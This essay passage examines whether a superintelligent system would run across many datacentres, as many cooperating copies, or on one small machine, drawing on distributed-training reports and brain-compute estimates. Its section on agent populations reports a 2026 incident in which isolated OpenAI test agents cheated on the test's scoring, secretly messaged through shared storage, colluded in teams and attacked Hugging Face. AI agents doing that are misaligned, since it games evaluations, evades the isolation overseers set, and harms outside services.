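Machines dropped out while they were averaging their gradients, and some averaged with only a tenth of their peers. Failures were too frequent for Pluralis to repeat every failed round, so it let training continue and had the machines average a sample of their weights directly every five steps to keep the weights from drifting apart.

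Slow links should be less of a problem for larger models. If a developer doubles the width of a model, the intermediate results double in size but the arithmetic in each layer quadruples, so the machines spend more of their time computing. Pipeline splitting spreads a system more thoroughly than DiLoCo does. In the Pluralis run, no participant needed to hold a complete model, whereas each DiLoCo site has one that could run without the others.

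### Reinforcement learning at a distance

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, is better suited to slow links. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the chip time goes into the attempts, which separate machines can make without exchanging data. Each attempt is text, usually well under a megabyte, while a full set of gradients can be many gigabytes.

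The machines need the new weights after each adjustment. For a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits, the weights take up 64 gigabytes and take about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep making attempts during the download, using an older version of the model that is often two to five steps behind.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report from the company Prime Intellect, describes the first large experiment of this kind with open participation. The run further trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes contributed attempts, and these machines used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights. Most of the work was therefore widely spread, but adjusting the weights still required a smaller group of better-equipped machines. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised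 cluster for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

This arrangement might suit a superintelligent system that learned from its own work. Copies at many sites would do useful tasks, send the results to wherever training took place, and receive new weights from time to time. None of these steps needs fast links between sites.

### Results from runs on several continents

Training a model from scratch is a harder test. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect and 30 contributors trained on a trillion tokens. They used up to 14 servers, each with eight H100 chips, in five countries on three continents. The connections between servers ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. The servers worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time (100 inner steps), then exchanged updates in 8-bit form for one to seven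 minutes. They spent 83% of the time computing when they were spread over several continents, and 96% when all were in the United States.

A fast link could suddenly slow down for no obvious reason, and because the servers passed their updates around a ring, one slow link delayed them all. The software kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring so that its slowest link was as fast as possible.

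In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model seven times larger on 1.1 trillion tokens. They call it the largest run of its kind so far, in both compute and model size. It used SparseLoCo with 30 inner steps per round, and up to 20 participants contributed to each update. Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point. Because strangers might send useless or malicious updates, software tested a sample of them to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and chose which ones to include. It also checked whether an update helped more on the participant's own data than on other data, to catch people who copied someone else's work.

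Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give this figure for downloads at up to 500 megabits per second and uploads at up to 110, but those speeds seem too low. At the compression they describe, one update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload, and the updates from 19 other participants would take about ten minutes to download. Links about eight times faster would fit the 70-second average, so they may have meant megabytes, or the speed for each chip rather than each participant. Links that fast are ordinary for a datacentre, though not for a home.

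Google's experiment was smaller but is probably a better guide to what large companies might do. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips, called a learner, trains without waiting for the others. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments of the weights from whichever learners are ready, merges them and sends the result back. Learners that have processed more text count for more in the merge. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company would reserve more bandwidth in advance for a serious run.

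| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Links | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 112 H100s on three continents | 0.5–4 Gb/s | below Llama 2 7B on all seven tests |
| Pluralis's model | 7.5 billion | over 1,700 consumer GPUs | from 0.08 Gb/s | close to a standard model in a separate 8-billion-parameter test |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 participants with eight or more B200s each | 0.5 Gb/s down, 0.11 up, as stated | above Llama 2 70B on two of seven tests |
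| Google's model | 12 billion | eight learners in four US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | speed only; quality tests used smaller models |

Lidin and colleagues' comparisons with Llama 2 don't isolate the effect of distance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 70B 65.6%, although Meta used nearly twice as much text. But Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and better training data could easily have made up for any drop in performance caused by slow links. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve. Measuring how much spreading out the training hurts performance would require training the same model on the same data twice, once in a single datacentre and once across many.

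### What spreading costs

Such comparisons exist, but their results differ. Epoch AI, drawing on a 2025 study by Zachary Charles and colleagues, estimates that going from one DiLoCo node to eight is equivalent to dividing compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in nodes had the same effect, a run over 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a centralised one.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that training spread over eight learners matches ordinary training. They trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters both ways. On text, the spread-out version's average score was 0.7 points lower for the smallest model and 0.2 to 0.3 points higher for the other two. On images, it was lower for all three, by 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 points.

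Their own data give a rough idea of how much a 1.5-fold difference in compute should change scores. When they trained the smallest model in the ordinary way on ten times as much text, its average score rose by 6.7 points on text tests and 9.6 on image tests. At that rate, 1.5 times as much compute would add about 1.2 points on text and 1.7 on images. The text results suggest that the loss at eight sites is smaller than Epoch AI's estimate, while the image results don't rule that estimate out. With long training, the smallest model did slightly better on both kinds of test when its training was spread out, so the loss may also shrink as runs get longer.

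Adding more sites is likely to be harder. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the changes from different learners point nearly at right angles to each other. Averaging M such changes gives a shared step only about 1/√M as long as each one, or about a quarter as long with 16 learners. They corrected for this by averaging lengths and directions separately, which helped a great deal. Even so, the small model's average score on images fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6 with 16. They expect larger models and longer training to reduce the problem, but 16 learners is still far fewer than 10,000.

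These losses come from slow links rather than distance. Epoch AI's 23 sites would exchange gradients at every step and lose nothing in quality. If they used DiLoCo instead, the 1.5 rule implies that the run would need about 1.8 times as much compute, which would waste nearly half of the $240 billion spent on buildings and chips. Even a 1% loss would cost several times the $410 million price of the fibre. So a company that can afford a 10 GW network has little reason to accept slow links, unless it wants to use chips that would otherwise be idle.

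Google has another reason to loosen the connections, even on one site, which is that chips fail. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training one failure can stop everything. Douillard compares 88% useful work under Decoupled DiLoCo with 27% under ordinary data parallelism, but the 27% is for a system that can't carry on with fewer chips. The technical paper gives 58% for one that can. These figures come from simulated failures, since Google's actual experiments used thousands of chips at most. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that chips never fail when they worked out how large one tightly connected machine could get, but such frequent failures would be a serious problem for that machine. The ability to carry on after failures would also help a spread-out system survive the loss of a whole site.

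### Who could build one

The largest companies have taken some steps towards training one model across several datacentres. Google has split a training run between neighbouring buildings, and Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA has tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two datacentres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a long-distance network that would let its AI datacentres in different regions train together. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) described Decoupled DiLoCo, which was still research in July 2026, as a way to use idle capacity across Google's datacentres. These tests and plans show that one company could spread a system over a continent, but they aren't evidence that any company has trained a leading model that way.

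Groups that pool other people's chips are much further behind. As of December 2025, according to Epoch AI, their largest training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of that year. But the compute used in their runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading developers. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years.

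Covenant-72B doesn't quite fit that trend. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³. The two reports are fifteen months apart, so training compute grew roughly fivefold a year, no faster than it did for the leading developers. This is a reason not to rely on the earlier trend, though two runs are too few to establish a new one.

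The chips exist, at least in principle. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest single site had less than 2% of them. Getting enough owners to contribute them is difficult. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day run would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what Llama 3 took. Bitcoin pays its participants, who have built up about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware would buy roughly a gigawatt site, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

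From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that the pooled networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but doubts that they will catch up with the leading developers this decade. Even if they stay behind, they could produce fairly capable models without any large datacentre, which would complicate rules based on compute thresholds. A frontier system spread over many sites would more likely belong to a single company with its own fibre and a few dozen very large buildings.

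## The case for many copies acting together

A company that can afford to train a model can usually afford to run many copies of it at once. The 3,800 chips that trained Mistral's Large 4 could hold about 475 copies of its weights, at eight chips per copy. The biggest developers use far more chips. If one of them trained a model that could do a good researcher's job, it might have thousands of copies at work within days. On this view, the superintelligence would be the whole population of copies, even if no single copy were cleverer than a talented human.

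In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

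Bostrom expected a collective to do best on problems that divide into parts that can be solved and checked separately. He doubted that more minds could always make up for less capable ones, since an office building full of hack writers might never produce a novel like Proust's. But he thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence he described (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the other two.

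### One project or a whole economy

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI system might use each improvement to its own design to find more, and go from below human ability to far above it before anyone could react. He has also claimed that such a system might need very little hardware. Hanson replied that ability consists mostly of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. He argued that no project makes more than a small share of these itself, so most gains come from trade and copying. He expected AI systems to improve together, as firms in an economy do.

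One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, which is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky had in mind. The tools were good, but the team never got ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky pointed instead to the human brain, which is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure. Yet people have changed the world far more than chimpanzees have, so a modest change to one design might enormously increase ability. Hanson attributed the increase to culture. Once people could copy each other's discoveries, knowledge built up across whole populations, which would make the human case an example of collective intelligence too.

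The models of the 2020s don't fully fit either position. A single model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, which looks more like Yudkowsky's general design than Hanson's collection of tools. But it learned from text that millions of people wrote, and several companies' models have so far remained close in ability.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) turned the economic picture into a model of AI development called "Comprehensive AI Services". In this model, general ability belongs to a large set of services, each with a limited task such as translation. One service develops new services, so the set can keep growing until it covers practically everything. An earlier talk with the same title (2018) explains that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Improvement comes from automating AI research one task at a time,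 and no system has to rewrite itself. This process produces agents, among other things, but doesn't depend on them.

Drexler also separated learning from acting. Each car in a self-driving fleet can collect experience, which the developer combines to train one model for all of them. Copies of a language model could learn the same way. Drexler considered his account compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, so it leaves open whether one company would own all the services.

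Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI, which they define as the ability to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could find news and company filings, a second could extract the figures, a third could run code to analyse trends, and a coordinator could combine the results. They expect such arrangements to spread mainly because of cost, since a business rarely needs the most powerful model for every task and can send much of the work to cheaper specialised agents.

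AI agents also have some advantages over human staff. They can exchange large amounts of text quickly, and a coordinator can in principle deal with every member without layers of managers. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents are less likely to work against each other if they are copies of one model. Using copies conflicts somewhat with the idea of a patchwork, which gets its general ability from members with different skills. Copies can have different tools and instructions, but they start with the same knowledge and the same gaps.

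### Messages and activations

Copies of a model can work far apart because they exchange messages, while the parts of a single model have to exchange activations, the intermediate results of its layers. In the largest Llama 3 model, the activations contain 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, while a token of ordinary English text takes up about 4 bytes. If an operator puts half of the layers in one city and half in another, the activations cross the link once per token, but if the operator splits every layer between the two cities, the chips have to combine results about twice in each of the 126 layers.

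| What crosses the link | Data per token | Bandwidth for 100 tokens per second | Travel time per token over 4,800 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text between two copies | about 4 bytes | 3 kilobits per second | none while each copy works alone |
| Activations, with half the layers in each city | 33 kilobytes | 26 megabits per second | 48 milliseconds, including the return |
| Activations, with every layer split | 8 megabytes | 6.6 gigabits per second | about 6 seconds |

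Even the simplest way of splitting a model between two cities requires sending about 8,000 times as much data per token as sending text does, and splitting every layer requires about 2 million times as much. Travel time is an even bigger problem. A model with half its layers in each city could produce at most 20 tokens per second for any one conversation, and a model with every layer split would take ten minutes to produce a hundred tokens. Two complete copies, however, can each work at full speed for an hour and then send a page of text, which arrives 24 milliseconds later.

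The distance between copies would hardly matter, even if they ran much faster than people. For a copy running a thousand times faster than a human, a 24-millisecond delay would be like 24 seconds, which is a short wait for a reply to an email.

Copies that exchange text leave out most of what they have worked out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off. A single agent has its whole history available at every step, while agents in a group have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it.

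### Populations of agents in 2026

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from that platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average.

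A company can run a population of thirty thousand agents, but the figure isn't evidence that they work as one, because it would be the same if every agent had an unrelated job. Anthropic also said that its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development but wasn't fully autonomous in any part that the company measured. People still supervised the work, so the agents were part of a human organisation rather than a replacement for it.

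An unplanned incident provides better evidence of cooperation. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way in about five days (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

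The agents divided the work. One that had started the message board passed its results to another with the same task and a larger computing budget. The second agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of them further. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. So the agents formed a hierarchy, although Tomašev and colleagues had suggested that AI groups might need less of one. They also developed rules for stopping each other. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an agent that gave up a plan to contact a real person after another agent vetoed it.

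Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or several created by one agent. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she reports that the agents were completely separate but formed large teams. Many helped others without any benefit to their own tasks, and some projects continued after the agents working on them had finished their runs.

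All this took very little communication. The group sent a message or file about every six seconds. Even if each had been a megabyte, the average traffic would have been about 1.3 megabits per second, far less than an ordinary home connection can carry. The agents were in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), which may all have been in one building, so the incident isn't an example of a system spread over long distances. But agents on different continents could have used the same channel almost as easily.

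The incident also weakens one of Drexler's arguments. He held that collusion among advanced AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, which is part of why he thought a world of many services could be safe. Here more than a thousand agents colluded within days, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. Drexler could reply that these agents were unusually likely to cooperate because they had similar tasks and a common obstacle, and most of the activity came from one model. Different services with different jobs might find it much harder to collude.

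METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered only part of July. They had so many long transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable. Hundreds of agents probably did cooperate, since the investigators had their messages, but details such as how many assignments came from one agent are less certain.

### When a group does better than one agent

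Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups under controlled conditions. They used models from three companies and six sets of tasks, and tried five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose separate results the software combines at the end;
- a centralised group, in which a coordinator hands out work and checks it;
- a decentralised group, whose members talk to each other directly;
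- a hybrid of the last two.

This made 260 combinations, in which they kept the tools, the instructions and the total computing budget the same for groups and single agents.

The results depended mostly on the task. A centralised group did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Decentralised groups did 9.2% better at searching the web. But on planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on the ones before, all four kinds of group did 39 to 70% worse. The agents had to share a fixed budget and used much of it to coordinate, so each had less left for planning.

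Checking also mattered. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times because mistakes weren't checked before they reached the final answer, while a coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent could already do more than 45% of the tasks. These numbers are a rough guide at best, since the formula used to predict performance accounts for only about 37% of the variation between results. The formula was better at choosing between arrangements, and correctly predicted the best one in 87% of the cases set aside for testing.

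Adding agents can also make a group perform worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that when all members run on one model, performance first improves as the group grows, then peaks and declines. The number of tokens grows with the square of the number of agents, as it would if every agent read every other agent's messages. In each round, 10 agents would then read 90 messages in total, and 1,200 agents would read over 1.4 million. The Hugging Face agents partly avoided this by splitting into teams, as large companies do.

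Some groups may not be necessary. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a group's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. For example, a single agent with the search tool, the document reader and the ability to run code could probably write the whole financial report that Tomašev and colleagues describe. But a single agent starts to choose the wrong skills when its library becomes large and contains many similar ones.

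These studies are weaker evidence against a superintelligent population than they may seem. A fixed budget fairly tests how efficiently a group uses computing power, but the main advantage of copies is that they can use more of it. Even if ten thousand copies waste half the power of ten thousand extra servers, they can still use far more of it than one agent thinking in sequence. The 45% result also concerns tasks that one agent can often do already, whereas a superintelligent population would be most useful for tasks where a single copy nearly always fails.

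Work that has to happen in sequence is a more lasting obstacle. If a tenth of a project must be done one step after another, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster than one copy. Some steps also depend on events outside the computer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises an essay in which Anthropic says that no AI system could learn what a drug does over decades in less time than that. Adding copies wouldn't speed up work like this, though faster or cleverer copies might help a little.

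### Can a group do what no member can?

In one sense, a group of agents can clearly do more than any one of its members. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks. A group of hundreds could lose several attempts this way and share what it learned, which an agent with only one attempt could not do. This advantage comes from numbers, so a single agent with the same total budget and as many attempts might have got equally far, though more slowly.

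Running many copies can make a very unreliable system reliable. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, then 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. This helps only if someone can recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which is easy for a computer program that either works or doesn't, but hard for a theory of history. The attempts must also be reasonably independent. Copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more copies won't help if the solution requires an idea that the model cannot form.

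Human history is the best argument that a group can get past this limit. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, but none of them could have designed an aeroplane. Even now, no single person could design and build a modern one with all its parts and materials. Humanity as a whole can, because each generation builds on what earlier ones learned. A population of copies could accumulate knowledge in the same way, and faster, since they can read each other's results within seconds. It is uncertain whether today's models can do this for years without also accumulating mistakes. In the period METR studied, the Hugging Face agents kept projects going for days at most.

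### One system or many

Copies of a model don't form one system just because they share the same weights. Two strangers can each ask the same model for a recipe, and the two copies that answer won't interact. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board, although some of them probably ran on the same model as those that did.

Agents can also act together without having identical weights. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) identifies an internal OpenAI model as the main one in the attack, but estimates that a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. Agents running on the two models worked on the same projects.

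A better test is whether the copies, like the staff of a company, pursue common goals, share records and take over each other's work. By this test, the Hugging Face agents were partly one system. They shared a record on the message board, and some gave up their own chances of success for the group. When one agent's budget ran low, another continued its work. But agents joined the attack for different reasons, including finding solutions to their own tasks, and they used several separate message boards. They were perhaps closer to a group of contractors who had hastily organised themselves than to a single mind.

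The answer can also change without any change to the hardware. Copies working on separate jobs could become one organisation if somebody gave them a common goal and a place to leave messages for each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect there may be no clear moment when a network of agents becomes a general intelligence. They suggest judging by whether the network routinely solves tasks, across many fields, that no member can solve alone.

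Bostrom thought that a collective might eventually become a single mind if its members became increasingly integrated. Copies of a language model might do this by sharing activations directly instead of writing to each other. They would lose much less information in each exchange, but they would need the fast links that a single model needs, so they could no longer be far apart.

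## The case for a single small machine

The amount of hardware a population of copies needs depends on how little one capable mind can run on. The human brain suggests that a mind can run on very little. It takes up about 1.4 litres and uses about 20 watts, so a 100 MW datacentre draws as much power as 5 million brains. Human brains produced all of science, so intelligence at that level can't require a datacentre in principle.

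Brains aren't made of chips, though, and nobody knows how to build a brain. To work out the size of a computer that could match one, we have to estimate how much arithmetic and memory a chip would need to do the same job.

### Counting the brain's operations

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec made an early estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina seems to check about a million points for edges or motion ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions to check each point, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

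Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered four methods of answering that question and consulted more than 30 experts. His "mechanistic method" counts the signals between neurons. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. The method multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the number of spikes that pass through each one per second and by the number of FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of one spike.

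Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Multiplied together, these ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published the report, he said 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, argued for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He went through the same three numbers:

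1. He takes 10¹⁴ synapses. The higher figure of 10¹⁵ seems to come from an unexplained number in a neuroscientist's talk, and from a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex have.
2. He keeps the range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, but considers 0.1 the better guess.
3. He takes 1 FLOP per spike. He cites a study which suggests that the synapses and branches of a cortical neuron mostly do simple logic, though he strongly suspects they do other things as well.

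The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Byrnes treats the top of this range as a very conservative upper limit. An RTX 4090, the best home gaming graphics card when he wrote, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Byrnes has another reason to think the limit is generous: an AI system would need only the brain's method of learning and thinking, not the neurons that carry it out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly with far less work than it would need to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes guesses that leaving out the neurons reduces the work by a factor of about 100, but says he offers no justification for the number.

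In December 2025 he added an example from video games. A programmer had tried to imitate a 1990 games console perfectly on a modern PC, and even a 3-gigahertz processor struggled, although the console ran at 3 megahertz. Less exact imitations had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so the exact version needed a processor over 100 times faster. The example illustrates the principle well, but the factor for a brain could be quite different.

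The figure of 1 FLOP per spike has the least support. If a spike needs 100 FLOP, the estimate rises to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 120 graphics cards. But if Byrnes is right about how much computation is saved by not simulating neurons, the two factors cancel and one card is enough again.

### How much a person knows

The card must also store what the system has learned. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and if each stores one number, the total is tens of terabytes. Byrnes estimated how much information a person knows and got a figure thousands of times smaller.

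He compares people with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that its 175 billion parameters could be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and that it contains 100 times as much knowledge as any person has about things like vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. The parts of the cortex that store it make up roughly a tenth of the total, so the whole cortex would hold around 10 gigabytes, or at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes). As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount.

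That makes only a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which seems very wasteful. Byrnes replies that synapses perform calculations as well as store information. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for it. The visual cortex probably also has to learn the same edge detector separately for each part of the visual field, whereas a computer can store it once.

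An RTX 4090 reads its memory at 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires even this much reading. People often fail to make a connection until someone reminds them of what they know, which suggests that most of their knowledge is inactive at any moment.

From this he concluded that there was a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed. By "human-level" he means as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann. Both estimates are for three years after it becomes widely known how to build such a system, which allows time to make it efficient.

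In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections to the post. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books alone would take up perhaps 3 gigabytes as compressed text, and Peek also memorised things that compress badly, such as phone books. This made Byrnes more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes than 10. He also admitted that he had confused the amount of useful information the brain stores with its capacity. A learner may need much spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case one turns out to be right. He thinks this matters less than 1% of the time in ordinary thinking, and he left his odds unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

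The tenfold increase matters more for the hardware than Byrnes suggests. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit. The PC's main memory could hold the rest, but the card reads it far more slowly than its own. The argument for a single card now depends on most memories being dormant, which he had originally presented as an added advantage. Otherwise the system would need about five 4090s, or one desktop computer with more memory, like the 512-gigabyte Apple machine that ran Mistral's Large 4.

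### Claims about much smaller machines

Yudkowsky went much further in a conversation that Byrnes quotes, saying that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence to run at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also "wouldn't be surprised" if human programmers managed it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Such a computer ran roughly 100 million instructions per second, a millionth of Byrnes's limit.

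Byrnes found no written justification for these claims. He objects that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to store what a person knows, and that it is too slow to make up for this by working things out again each time. It may not even be fast enough to do a few operations on every pixel of a video feed.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who works on neural networks and graphics chips, quotes Yudkowsky's more general reasons in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). One is that a chip can do a billion operations one after another each second, while a neuron can do only about 100, and some problems take much less computation when solved in a long sequence of steps. Cannell replies that a modern chip has almost 100 billion transistors, and that running one instruction at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. This is a good answer for modern chips,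 but a weaker one for a 1995 processor, which had far fewer transistors.

Chess offers some support for small machines. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Byrnes checked this roughly. He thinks a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that an intelligence only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would easily outdo human scientists.

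Cannell doesn't think such examples carry over to the real world. A tiny program can predict everything that happens in a board game, so a larger network has nothing more to learn, and most of a human brain is wasted on it. Some scientific problems may be as self-contained as chess, and a small machine might be superhuman at those. But a system that outperformed people in practically all intellectual work would need to know far more about the world.

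### Training a mind on one graphics card

Byrnes's 2023 estimate was for running a finished system. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he also claimed that one consumer GPU, or something like it, would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. The subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to an old scenario in which a small team with little hardware builds a superintelligence in weeks or months.

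The claim depends on Byrnes being right that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much training, data or supporting software developers add, and that someone will find a very different kind of algorithm that can. He states this premise without arguing for it and accepts that he could be wrong. His main evidence for a better algorithm is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million similar units and in his view learns nearly everything from scratch. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, so the design can't be enormously complicated. But nobody knows how it works, and existing simulations of it can do very little.

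The human brain also uses surprisingly little computation to grow up. Developing from a baby into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this with researcher Holden Karnofsky's estimate, based on language models, that the ratio might be several hundred million for AI.

Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/600 of what Meta used to train Llama 3. But an RTX 4090 at full speed would still need 24 years. Training a system on one card in a reasonable time would require the factor of 100 that Byrnes assumed without justification, which would cut the 24 years to about three months. The system would also have to take in a childhood's worth of experience in that time. Without the factor of 100, a developer could perhaps use 100 cards, which might take up a room rather than a datacentre.

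Byrnes thinks that once the new method shows any impressive results, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. The brain is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, since no brain has ever been superintelligent. Even von Neumann was not an expert in surgery, Chinese law and thousands of other fields. At 100 gigabytes per expert, the knowledge of a thousand experts would fill 100 terabytes, or the memory of about five of today's racks, though the total would be smaller because much of it would overlap. Byrnes answers that a good enough learner doesn't need all this knowledge in advance. People can take up industrial design without anyone redesigning their brains, and he expects a copy of such an AI to "just figure it out" in the same way.

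### Why nobody has found it

One objection is that if an algorithm this powerful and cheap existed, someone would have found it already, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gives examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. It may have a short and elegant proof that is hard to find.

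Wheels on suitcases are a poor comparison because hardly anyone was looking for them, whereas companies have spent billions of dollars on AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, but nobody knows whether it has a short proof. So Byrnes's case depends mostly on the cortex, which he himself calls the strongest argument.

Cannell thinks researchers have already found the cortex's method, and that it is much the same as the one behind language models. In the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post, he cites experiments in which activity in the brain's language areas resembled activity inside language models. He thinks these areas and the models mostly do the same computations on completely different hardware.

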